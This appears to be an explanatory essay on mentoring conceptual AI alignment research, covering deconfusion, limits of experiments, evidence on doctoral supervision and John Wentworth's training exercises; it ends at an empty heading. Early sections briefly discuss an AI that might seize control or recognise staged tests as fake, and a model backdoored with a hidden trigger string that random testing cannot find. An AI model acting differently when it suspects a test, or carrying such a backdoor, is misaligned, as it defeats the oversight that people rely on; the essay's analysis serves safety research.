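# Mentoring conceptual and theoretical alignment research without empirical feedback

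## Conceptual alignment research and what can be checked without experiments

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than those people. Most of this research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure its behavior or examine its internals, and publish the results. A smaller part, conceptual alignment research, mainly produces arguments, definitions and problem statements. It includes agent foundations, the conceptual and mathematical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and optimization are, for the sake of alignment. Much of agent foundations began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, takes a related theoretical approach in which one person proposes an alignment plan and another looks for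 a plausible story in which it fails.

Newcomers often learn conceptual alignment research from a mentor, during a doctorate, in a job, or in a program such as MATS, which places new researchers with established ones for some months. The mentor teaches techniques and also judgment about which problems are worth a year of work, which definitions are sound enough to build on, and where an argument has a hole. In experimental fields, researchers learn much of this judgment from experiments, which are the most familiar kind of feedback signal (any evidence that a piece of work is right or wrong). Mentors in conceptual research have to find other signals.

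The aim of this work also makes success hard to recognize. Nate Soares (2018), in a strategy update for MIRI, called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer. At twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he didn't need to be as clever as Georg Cantor to learn them. People can pass on deconfusion to others, most reliably after formalization, which turns an informal idea into mathematical definitions and claims. Michael Faraday needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to convey his intuitions about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell, after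 reading them, wrote the content in three lines.

A mentee in agent foundations usually works before anyone has written the three lines. Soares conceded that, for now, observers must recognize such progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding makes possible. He also wrote that MIRI's older agenda had required new hires to match the existing staff extremely closely in research taste. This is a demanding way to cope with a shortage of feedback.

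### Why experiments do not settle the questions

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that nobody can safely run the most important test of whether a highly capable AI system would take control from humans, which is to give it a real opportunity to do so. If the system failed the test, the result would be the catastrophe itself. Researchers can stage fake opportunities, but a capable system might recognize that they are fake.

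Carlsmith does not think this rules out an empirical answer, because people often predict unobserved cases from observed ones. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob would not stab him with a butcher knife, even though he has never handed Bob one. The question is then whether a real opportunity differs from the staged ones in a way that changes behavior. Evidence about present systems bears on this, but it still takes a conceptual argument to show that they are like future systems in the relevant respect.

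*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle as a measurement problem. It says that research has to aim at proxies for alignment, such as honesty, because developers cannot put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. An experimenter can measure a proxy very precisely, but greater precision does not settle whether a high score means that the system is safe.

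Sometimes a research question is hard because its terms are unclear. Soares observes that chess and Go programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo seem harmless partly because they reason about a board and not about the world. But it is unclear what reasoning about the world means. If it means building a small internal representation of reality, we still have to explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. An experimenter who wanted to detect "reasoning about the world" inside a network would first have to decide what to look for, and making that decision is most of the problem. Assumptions and vocabulary of this kind make up a framing, which determines what would count as an answer before anyone looks for one.

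Other claims concern the worst case. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a model, so that it misbehaves only when its input contains a particular string of twenty letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so a tester who tries a billion at random and sees no misbehavior has learned almost nothing about whether a backdoor exists. To show that a defense works against every possible trigger, researchers have to reason about all the triggers at once, by defining what the attacker may do and then writing a proof.

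### A week with a probe and a week with a definition

Take two mentees who start on the same Monday. The first works in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and trains a probe: a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and tries to predict some property of the text the network is processing, for instance whether a statement is true. By Tuesday she has a few thousand labeled statements. On Wednesday the probe gets 94 percent of the held-out statements right, where guessing would get 50. Her mentor asks whether it has only learned the topic, so on Thursday she tries it on statements about a different subject, and accuracy falls to 61 percent. By Friday she knows that her first interpretation was too generous. (The figures are invented, but the sequence is ordinary.)

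She can learn to write, run and debug an experiment from results that arrive within minutes or hours. Learning when to abandon a direction takes weeks, because the consequences take that long to show, and learning to come up with good research ideas takes even longer. A sensible mentor lets her build up the quicker skills first on a borrowed project, perhaps a small extension of a published paper.

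The second mentee wants to define "goal" for AI systems. By Wednesday he has a definition he likes, and by Friday he has written three pages and feels he has made progress. No accuracy figure has dropped, and his week would have gone the same way if the definition were useless. He also cannot put off the slow skills as his colleague did, because from the first day his work consists of choosing what to define and recognizing when one definition is deeper than another.

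The contrast is one of degree. Even with a score of 94 percent, the probe may be detecting something that correlates with truth in her dataset rather than truth itself, and working out which takes conceptual thought. Carlsmith therefore classifies research by how it can be evaluated, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation.

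### What can stand in for an experiment

The second mentee does have ways to find out whether he is wrong. He can try to prove something, look for a counterexample, work through a concrete example, derive a prediction about existing systems, or ask another researcher.

Suppose he defines a system as having a goal if its behavior maximizes some utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every possible course of events). For any system that behaves in a determinate way, we can choose a utility function that assigns 1 to each course of events in which the system does exactly what it would in fact do in those circumstances, and 0 to all others. The system then always scores 1, the highest possible score. Every such system therefore has a goal, even a rock, so the definition can't separate systems that have goals from systems that don't. The mentee doesn't have to accept this on anyone's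 authority, because he can check the proof himself. A proof is the firmest signal he can get, and he can work through one this short in an afternoon.

A proof shows only what follows from its definitions. Even if he had proved a more favorable result, he would still not know whether his formal "goal" matched what people worry about in an AI. A failed proof attempt is harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, or he may just not have found the proof yet.

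He tries again, proposing that a system has a goal if it brings about the same end state from many starting points and does so again after a disturbance. A colleague replies with the example of a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there after a push. One good counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and this one shows that his conditions are too weak, provided he agrees that marbles have no goals. If he decides instead that the marble has a very minimal goal, the two of them disagree about the concept, and more examples of this kind won't settle the disagreement. If nobody finds a counterexample, the reason may be that people didn't look hard enough or that they all imagined similar cases.

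Concrete examples catch vagueness more than falsehood. When the mentee applies his definition to a chess program, he has to say where the program ends and its surroundings begin, over what stretch of time he is judging it, and whether "checkmate" is one end state or millions. Often the definition turns out not to have said. The risk is in the choice of example, since an author tends to pick the case he had in mind when he wrote the definition, and that case fits. (John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has built training exercises for this kind of work.)

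Experiments can partly test a conceptual claim if it makes a prediction about existing systems. For example, if "goal" marks a real distinction, a network that has learned to pursue a coin at the end of a corridor should behave differently from one that has learned to run to the end, and an experimenter can move the coin to see which a network does. Carlsmith notes that as AI systems improved, researchers became able to test hypotheses about deception and oversight that had begun as pure theory. A successful prediction shows that a concept applies at least partly to present networks, but the concept may not hold for much more capable ones. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the extra assumptions that connected the theory to the network, and the theorist will usually be tempted to blame them.

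The remaining signal is another researcher's judgment, the only one of these signals that addresses whether the definition was worth having. A proof will not show that the mentee has answered a question nobody needed answered, or that someone abandoned the same idea years ago for a good reason. If a reader objects that the definition ignores systems able to rewrite their own goals, the mentee can check and see that it does, but neither of them can check the reader's impression that the definition is complete. A reader who works in the same framing will also tend to overlook the same things as the mentee.

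### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Mentoring relies heavily on that last signal, so it matters how good a mentor's intuition is likely to be. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed the general question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition succeeds, but they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory. In their account, intuition is skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and good feedback.

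Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, without at first being able to say how. Long-range political forecasters fail the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to foresee.

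Conceptual alignment research seems to require some intuitions that mentors can train through feedback and others that they mostly can't yet. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that lists mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, and a mentor who has seen hundreds of proofs succeed or fail has had the right kind of practice for sensing that a lemma is false. A hunch that a research agenda will still matter when much more capable systems arrive is closer to a long-range forecast, and hardly anyone has had feedback on such hunches because almost no agenda has run its course. Kahneman and Klein call being expert at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor, for example, may be excellent on accounts receivable but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Theory mentors are probably similar, though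 nobody appears to have measured this.

Misleading feedback is worse than no feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he repeatedly made his predictions come true by infecting them. An influential mentor can end up in a milder version of this position. If he tells his mentees that a research direction is hopeless, they abandon it and nothing comes of it, which makes his record look good even if he was wrong.

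The mentor also can't tell by introspection which of his intuitions are good. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends more on the internal consistency of the information behind a judgment than on its quality, so thin, redundant evidence can produce great certainty. A framing that someone has refined for ten years will be very consistent, so he may feel sure of it even if it is wrong.

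### How hard conceptual work is to evaluate

Carlsmith discusses evaluation because he wants to know whether AI systems could do alignment research that humans can trust, but much of his discussion also applies to a human mentee. He sorts research by how people check it. In some areas, researchers track a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they think about the work and argue about it, without being shown the correct answer afterward. He includes philosophy, futurism, some political debate and a good deal of alignment theory in this last group. He considers humanity's record there "pretty weak", with disagreements that persist far longer than in the empirical sciences.

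Alignment has its own long-running disagreement, between Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people had spent ten years arguing over which of them to believe, though both were honest, and still could not work out who was right. One disagreement in a young field is weak evidence about what its experts could eventually settle. It is still a practical problem for mentees, because the verdict on their work may depend on who mentors them.

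Bowkis and colleagues go further, arguing that human judgment is systematically flawed on some alignment research tasks. They include steering a body of research, which involves deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. Their argument concerns AI research agents, but mentors make this kind of decision too. If the flaws are systematic, getting a second mentor's opinion will not remove them.

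The natural reply is that mathematics and philosophy have made progress for centuries without experiments. For mathematics Carlsmith agrees entirely. He classes it with normal science, because people have long been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct, even without a computer to check it. For philosophy he agrees in part: philosophers often share a view of what counts as a forceful objection or a good paper while they disagree about the answers. The clearest progress he sees there comes from proofs, impossibility results and plainly valid arguments, where the reader still has to decide whether to accept the premises. (Whether philosophers' trained judgment is steadier than other people's is a question that psychologists have put to the test.)

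How far this reassurance applies to agent foundations depends on what makes the work valuable. Much of the contribution of formal alignment research, Carlsmith writes, is supposed to be expressing an intuitive concept in rigorous terms, and no formal method can check whether the result captures the concept. A mentee could therefore prove a theorem about goals correctly and still be wrong about goals, because the formal definition doesn't match the intuitive concept.

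Carlsmith also doubts how much uncheckable work the field needs, and asks how much of it went into learning to build rockets or nuclear reactors. Soares uses rockets to argue for theory, citing a parable by Yudkowsky in which people try to land on the Moon before they have calculus or Newtonian mechanics. The parable is a good argument for theory, but a weaker one for theory that nobody can test, because physicists could test Newton's theory against the planets. Carlsmith still expects some conceptual work to be necessary on the way to safe superintelligence, and thinks some has already mattered.

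A mentor of humans has one advantage over someone reviewing an AI's output. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that we often have good grounds to believe a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right. A mentor who meets a mentee every week can also see whether the mentee went looking for the marble in the bowl himself, and what he did with the definition after finding the marble. Good habits of this kind make errors within a framing less likely to survive, but they protect much less against a wrong framing, particularly if the mentee took it from the mentor.

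## Doctoral supervision in pure mathematics and philosophy

Universities have long trained people to do research without experiments. A doctoral student in pure mathematics or philosophy works for several years under a supervisor, usually an established researcher in the same area, and they meet regularly to discuss what the student has written or tried to prove. This is the closest thing to an established model for mentoring in conceptual alignment research, and there is some evidence on how well it works.

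### How mathematicians supervise

A mathematics supervisor usually begins by choosing a problem or helping the student choose one. The problem has to be open, because a thesis must contain something new, but the student also needs a fair chance of solving it in about three years. Students can't easily judge this themselves, but the supervisor knows which questions good mathematicians have failed to answer and which nobody has tried with a newer method. When the student gets stuck, the supervisor often suggests a special case or a weaker claim.

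Suppose a student wants to prove that five colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions always differ. Mathematicians settled this in the nineteenth century, but the steps are typical. The supervisor suggests trying six colors first. Every map has a region with five neighbors or fewer, a fact the student can look up. He sets that region aside and colors the rest of the map by repeating the same step on the smaller map. When he puts the region back, its neighbors use at most five colors, so one is free. With only five colors, the argument fails only when the region has exactly five neighbors and each has a different color. The student now has a complete proof of a weaker result, and he knows where the stronger one gets difficult.

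The student still has to find out whether the difficulty comes from his method or from the problem itself. The mathematician Terence Tao (2024) has written that graduate students are often reluctant to leave their assigned problem, or the proof technique they took from a paper, and that it can take them some time to tell these two kinds of difficulty apart. In the map example, the difficulty comes from the method, because the student can always free a color for the last region by swapping two colors in part of the map. With four colors, this kind of swapping isn't enough. Alfred Kempe thought it was and published a proof in 1879. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake eleven years later.

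Students also have to learn what counts as a proof. In his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston recalls that he didn't really understand this when he started as a graduate student at Berkeley. He caught on gradually by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other students. People quoted certain results without proving them, which made him suspicious at first, but when he asked, they could explain the result or send him to someone who would. Specialists also knew that some published theorems were false, so a student who only read the journals could have built a thesis on one of them.

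Thurston argues that people communicate mathematics much better in conversation than in print. Within a subfield, one person can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and the 15- or 20-page paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation, people draw, gesture and make sound effects, and listeners can say which part they don't follow.

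He also thinks that people are usually not very good at checking whether a proof is formally correct, but quite good at noticing where it might be weak. His example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the approach, but the proof had a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair, with help from Richard Taylor.

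*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget the context of Thurston's essay. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, so he was defending himself as well as describing his profession.

### How philosophers supervise

Philosophy supervisors do much of their work by commenting on drafts. Suppose a student argues that a promise binds us because breaking it would disappoint someone who was counting on us. The supervisor asks about a promise to an uncle who never expected the student to keep it. Breaking that promise would disappoint nobody, yet it still seems wrong. The student can give up the claim, or he can distinguish what the uncle expects from what the uncle is entitled to expect, and base the obligation on the entitlement. The supervisor will then ask where the entitlement comes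 from, because if it comes from the promise, the student still hasn't explained why promises bind. After several rounds the claim is narrower and harder to attack. If all goes well, the student learns over several years to find such counterexamples himself before anyone else reads the draft.

The seminar adds readers who don't share the supervisor's views. This is useful because students pick up a department's assumptions along with its skills. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen suspected that he held one of his own views because he had studied at Oxford and not at Harvard.)

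A philosophy student can check an objection for himself, much as he could check a counterexample in mathematics. But if the objection is that his theory permits someone to break a particular promise, it counts against the theory only if he agrees that breaking the promise is wrong. Philosophy also has no equivalent of a completed proof, and an examiner can pass a thesis while still thinking its conclusion is false.

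### What students' later careers show

If supervisors pass their judgment on to students, the students of better supervisors should do better. But good students also look for good supervisors, so we would see the same pattern even if supervisors taught them nothing.

The economist Fabian Waldinger got around this problem in *Quality Matters* (2010) by studying the expulsion of mathematicians from German universities. In 1933 and 1934 the Nazi government dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen, while many departments lost nobody. The government did not choose whom to dismiss by how talented their students were, so Waldinger could compare the outcomes of students in the affected departments with those of students elsewhere. His data cover 690 people who received doctorates from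 33 departments between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited the papers its professors had published before the dismissals.

Waldinger estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in quality, roughly the step from an average department to a clearly good one, made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and added 6.3 lifetime citations. These effects were large compared with the averages in the sample, where 24 percent of students published in a top journal, 19 percent became full professors, and the average student received about 11 citations. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger ruled out that students suffered only because fewer professors were left to teach them.

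This is good evidence that students benefit from being around strong mathematicians. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole department. A student at Göttingen in 1934 might have lost his supervisor, but he had also lost lecturers, seminar discussion and well-connected people who could recommend him for a job.

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, to count how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 went on to train. It compared the real academic family tree with randomly rewired versions to determine how many students each group would be expected to train. Students whose supervisors trained fewer than three people went on to train 37 percent more students than expected. When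 supervisors trained ten or more, students from the first third of the supervisor's career trained 29 percent more than expected, and students from the last third trained 31 percent fewer.

Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy supervisors may give each student less time as their careers go on, or that ambitious students may seek out supervisors who are early in their careers. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. A supervisor's judgment presumably doesn't get much worse in the last third of a career, so the number of students is probably a poor measure of how much judgment a supervisor passed on, even though it correlates with publications and other marks of success.

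Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to isolate something closer to judgment. They used records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, and grouped mentors who were similar on eleven measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that the prizewinner already had a skill the usual measures had missed, and that students could learn it by working alongside the mentor. Students who graduated before the prize were 5.2 times more likely to win prizes themselves than students of the matched mentors, and 4.4 times more likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. When the researchers controlled for other influences, such as the student's own citations and coauthors, the estimates fell to 2.1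 and 1.4.

Ma and colleagues inferred the skill from the mentor's prize, though, and prizes also depend on reputation and on who nominates whom. They partly addressed this concern by looking at students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, and the raw differences were about the same.

Some of Ma and colleagues' other results matter more for mentors in alignment. For about ten years after graduation, the students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the comparison group, with 28 citations a year against 37, before overtaking it. Anyone who judged the mentors by their students' records after five years would have picked the wrong ones. Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote fewer of their papers with them. In the regression, the estimated odds of winning a prize were less than a quarter as high for a student who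 wrote every paper with the mentor as for one who wrote none. This may be partly because independent people succeed whoever supervises them. Mentors themselves seem to look for similarity. In an older study that Ma and colleagues cite, 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named as their most successful students those whose careers closely matched their own.

Economists have found a partly different pattern. In *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024), which covers eight highly selective economics programs, coauthoring with an adviser made no difference, and students whose research was close to their adviser's did better. Students of productive advisers also published more. But when Angrist and Diederichs compared whole schools, they found much weaker evidence that advisers caused any of this, and concluded that successful advisers may mainly attract students who were likely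 to succeed anyway. Waldinger's results are harder to explain this way, since the professors he studied did not leave because of their students.

All of these researchers counted publications, jobs, prizes or students. None of them measured judgment directly. To do that, they would have to ask students which problems will turn out to be solvable, or which of several proofs has a gap, record their answers, and check them once the truth is known. They could then see whether the answers improve over the doctorate, and whether they improve more under some supervisors.

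### Whether philosophical training makes judgment steadier

Researchers have come closer to testing judgment directly in philosophy, by looking for known errors. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral puzzles. Some concerned whether it is worse to harm a person as a means to an end than as a side effect, and others whether it is worse to act than to let something happen. The order of the puzzles should not affect a person's verdicts, but it affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, although they are supposed to be good at reasoning about principles.

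A second study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, also tested framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It used a well-known puzzle about an epidemic, in which the same outcome can be described as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider different versions of the case, but this did not reduce the effects.

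These results bear on counterexamples such as the marble in a bowl, which work only if the mentee agrees with the verdict. A mentee who has just agreed that a thermostat has a very simple goal may be more willing to say that the marble has a goal too. Nobody seems to have tested whether order affects verdicts of this kind. Asking the mentee to think it over may not be enough to guard against the problem, but a mentor could, with little effort, show the same cases to two readers in opposite orders.

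Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested verdicts on cases, so philosophers may still be better than other people at finding holes in an argument. There is some evidence that philosophy students learn to reason well. Prinzing and Vazquez found no strong evidence either way in an earlier review, then compared students across subjects in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025). Students who had stronger verbal abilities or were more curious and open-minded were more likely to choose philosophy. Even after adjusting for such differences, the study found that philosophy majors did better than all other majors on tests of verbal and logical reasoning, and on a measure of good intellectual habits.

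The study's subjects were undergraduates, so it shows little about doctoral supervision, and its adjustment may have missed some differences between the students. Together with the work on order effects, it suggests that a philosophical education helps more with one skill alignment theorists need, seeing what follows from a premise, than with another, deciding whether a premise about a strange case is true.

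### What carries over to alignment research

Everyone agrees on what a map and a neighbor are, so when the supervisor suggests using six colors, both supervisor and student know that the easier claim is about the same thing. A mentee trying to define "goal" can also start with an easier case, such as chess programs, but he may end up with a good definition of something else. Tao's distinction is also harder for him to draw, because if a difficulty disappears when he changes his definition, the old definition may have created it, or the new one may no longer describe what he was worried about.

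A mathematics student can also rely on a refereed literature and on specialists who mostly agree about what is true. When Thurston doubted a result, he could ask around. A new alignment theorist may get different answers from different people, as the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano suggests, and many of the texts he reads have never been refereed. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn wrote that Thurston's account might apply better to sciences with much less effective tools for establishing reliability. Alignment theory is such a field, but its theorists often have nothing as decisive as a failed proof, which in mathematics can overturn what the specialists believe.

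Doctoral supervision also gives students more time. The students Waldinger studied spent about three years on a thesis, after four or five years of courses. With weekly meetings, three years allow well over a hundred rounds of objection and revision, while a three-month placement allows about twelve. A short program can teach mentees to expect certain objections, but they will rarely see how a problem they chose turns out.

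Mathematics does offer a closer parallel, from a period when Thurston had few people to talk to. In his first field, the theory of foliations, he proved major theorems so fast that mathematicians began advising students to stay out of it. He blames his papers, which were hard for outsiders to learn from, and the lack of credit left for others to earn, rather than a shortage of interesting questions. When he later developed a new approach to three-dimensional spaces, most topologists did not know the geometry behind it. Some parts of his main proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse. So he concentrated on teaching people how he thought. He sent notes to about 1,200 people, went through the details with the few who were ready for them, and held back some proofs so that others could find their own. Eventually many mathematicians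 could work in the field without him.

A mentor in agent foundations, like Thurston, often works with concepts that few others share, and can copy much of his approach, including long conversations, informal notes, and problems left open on purpose. But Thurston had a proof that he had carefully checked and tested against independent information, so he had good reason to trust the way of thinking he taught. Without a comparable check, an alignment mentor who spreads a framing just as skillfully may be spreading a mistake.

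Mentees could benefit from a second supervisor who works in a different framing. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and neighboring fields, and found that people with several doctoral supervisors went on to train more students than people with one. When the supervisors came from very different intellectual backgrounds, more people trained many students, but more also trained none. A mentee could similarly waste a short placement trying to reconcile two framings.

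Ma and colleagues' findings on independence suggest that a mentee also needs room to work on problems other than the mentor's. Thurston thought that a supervisor has to stop thinking hard about a research direction in order to hand it to a student. This is fairly safe in mathematics, because a student who goes wrong will probably find out when a proof fails. A mentee in alignment theory may not find out if the mentor stops paying attention. The mentor might do better to act like a philosophy supervisor, who can let a student defend a view the supervisor rejects and still object to every draft.

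## John Wentworth's apprentice and his 2022 training exercises

Doctoral students learn research judgment slowly, mostly as a side effect of writing a thesis. In 2021 and 2022 John Wentworth tried to teach parts of it deliberately, first to one apprentice and then to the new researchers MATS placed with him. He called his subject "problems we don't understand". Working on such problems takes much the same skill as deconfusion, and Wentworth broke that skill into exercises that each fit in an afternoon.

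### What deconfusion consists of

Soares's boyhood puzzles about adding eight to infinity and subtracting infinity have clear answers once we stop treating infinity as a very large number. Cantor counted two collections as the same size if we can match their members one to one with none left over. If we add eight apples to the counting numbers, we can match the apples with 1 to 8, then 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and so on forever, so the new collection is the same size as the old one. When we subtract infinity from infinity, the answer depends on what we remove. Removing all the counting numbers leaves nothing, but removing only those above eight, which are also infinitely many, leaves eight. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, and we can't use it to conclude that 8 equals 0.

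Soares thinks conversations about AI risk used to be confused in a similar way. He recalls that in 1998 even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said intelligence was an incoherent concept, or that we could just unplug a dangerous machine. Someone who still believes one of these things would say they disagree with Soares, and there is no pairing argument to show them otherwise. He admits he still has to be careful not to talk nonsense about "optimization".

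*Deconfusion*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much alignment theory appears, defines the word narrowly as a branch of alignment research and broadly as something that applies to any subject. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued for the broad meaning in June 2021. He had come to see his doctoral thesis in computer science as deconfusion. In it, he took a formalism that was supposed to summarize several more familiar models, worked out how it was connected to them, and explained what the summary left out. His advisors were curious about the work, but neither they nor the reviewers really knew what to do with it.

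Shimi describes deconfusion as reducing a confusing idea to better understood ones, "with an application in mind". The application may be mere curiosity, but it determines which version of the idea is worth having. The result may be a definition, a new vocabulary for writing definitions, or a translation into a field that is already clearer. He also lists symptoms of confusion that a mentor can watch for, such as saying opposite things at different times or changing what a word means when challenged. For example, a mentee may say that an AI "wants" something, meaning that it makes plans, and then claim only that its behavior is predictable.

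To check the result, Shimi would ask whether a definition fits the original intuitions and whether it helps with the application. He concedes that people may dispute both answers. A commenter proposed the stricter test of whether you can write a computer program that has the property in question. Shimi agreed that this should be possible for a fully deconfused concept, but thought partial progress was useful too. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), he suggests habits such as listing positive and negative examples before formalizing anything, and later imagining that the formalization is wrong and looking for where it fails. He hoped someone would eventually write a textbook of deconfusion, but said he was far from able to do so himself.

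### The apprentice

Wentworth's apprentice was Aysajan, who taught at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. He had posted a request on LessWrong titled "Can I be your apprentice?". In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), Wentworth explained why he took him on.

He thought that unsolved problems in different fields resemble each other more than they resemble solved ones, so a person could train for them in general. He also thought that training beats selection when a job needs many skills. Suppose a job needs six unrelated skills, and one applicant in ten has any given one. An employer would have to see about a million applicants to find someone with all six, while teaching six skills takes only about six times as long as teaching one. These figures are illustrative. In practice skills tend to go together, which makes selection easier, and the comparison assumes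 that the skills can be taught. Finally, experts often cannot explain their most important skills or don't notice they have them. An apprentice can still pick these up by watching, trying and being corrected, ideally every day.

Wentworth kept most of the work away from alignment because he considered it a hard area to practice in. Aysajan studied a theorem that derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions, and looked for other systems that satisfy the same assumptions. He read through Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and a university's course catalogue. He and Wentworth also spent a couple of days discussing how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, a problem from Aysajan's research.

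Wentworth had meant to choose at random among people with basic technical skills, because he wanted to test training rather than selection. Aysajan's résumé was ordinary enough for this purpose, but he was unusually willing to ask strangers for an apprenticeship. A commenter who had trained an apprentice in another field with great success noted that his own selection had been stricter. Wentworth planned no measurements because he expected success to be obvious, so he could have recognized a spectacular success but probably not a modest one.

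In a comment posted after his first summer at MATS, Wentworth wrote that the plan had been to get a practice loop going on hard problems outside alignment, but he didn't think the loop ever properly started. He had given Aysajan a lot of freedom to choose problems, and thought in hindsight that he should have assigned them, especially early on, and left problem choice for later. He also thought he had taught technical content too soon. Aysajan lacked the habit of keeping a concrete example in mind while reading or listening, and Wentworth realized late how much this habit adds to the value of technical study. He also concluded that about three people working full-time in the same room stay far more focused than people in other arrangements, for the same amount of his attention.

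The first of these corrections brought Wentworth closer to the mathematics supervisor, who finds the student a problem and expects the student to learn to choose problems later. All the corrections are plausible, but they come from a teacher's impressions of one student. Wentworth did not report how much Aysajan had improved.

### Teams of three

In summer 2022 Wentworth put his MATS participants in teams of three, as he described in *MATS Models* (2022). Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", from "distiller" (someone who writes up difficult ideas clearly) and "facilitator". Everyone was supposed to do some of everything, but each person had to make sure the work in their own role got done when nobody else was doing it. People good at two of these jobs are rare, and people good at all three are rarer still. He thought that in teams of more than three, somebody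 usually ends up just watching.

Wentworth paired theory with experiment because he sees research as a search through a huge number of possible theories. Each yes-or-no fact that halves the candidates provides one bit of information, so twenty such facts reduce a million candidates to one. Experiments can supply many bits, but only if someone knows where to look, and the theorist's job is to work that out.

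Wentworth credits Soares with the claim that at most two people can work together on the hardest step in theoretical research, turning a vague intuition into a precise argument, and that the second person has to be a facilitator. He adds that he had not asked whether Soares endorsed this description. The facilitator asks for examples, summarizes what they have understood, and restates the central idea so that the theorist can correct them. They do not suggest solutions, point out flaws or contribute their own ideas.

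The reason is that vague ideas are easily lost. Suppose a theorist says that a trained network seems to "keep its promises to itself" but doesn't yet know what he means. A colleague suggests that he is talking about memory. The theorist is relieved to have a word for it and starts working on memory. But he may originally have noticed that later parts of the network rely on earlier parts to present information in a fixed format. If so, he has lost that idea, and neither of them knows it. A facilitator would have asked him for an example of such a promise and how the network could break it.

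Mentors are especially likely to do this kind of damage, because a mentee tends to assume that the mentor's version of an idea is better. But much of a mentor's job is to say that an idea is false, that someone tried it years ago, or that it isn't worth the trouble, and a facilitator who keeps to the rules can't say these things. The philosophy supervisor who asks about the promise to an uncle would be breaking the rules. So it makes sense to facilitate first and criticize later, and Wentworth had a separate exercise for criticism, a "game tree" of alignment strategies and the ways they fail.

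Facilitators probably can't avoid steering altogether. A facilitator who keeps asking for physical examples favors ideas that have them, and a theorist may drop a sound but very abstract idea because he has no more examples to give.

### Prototypical examples

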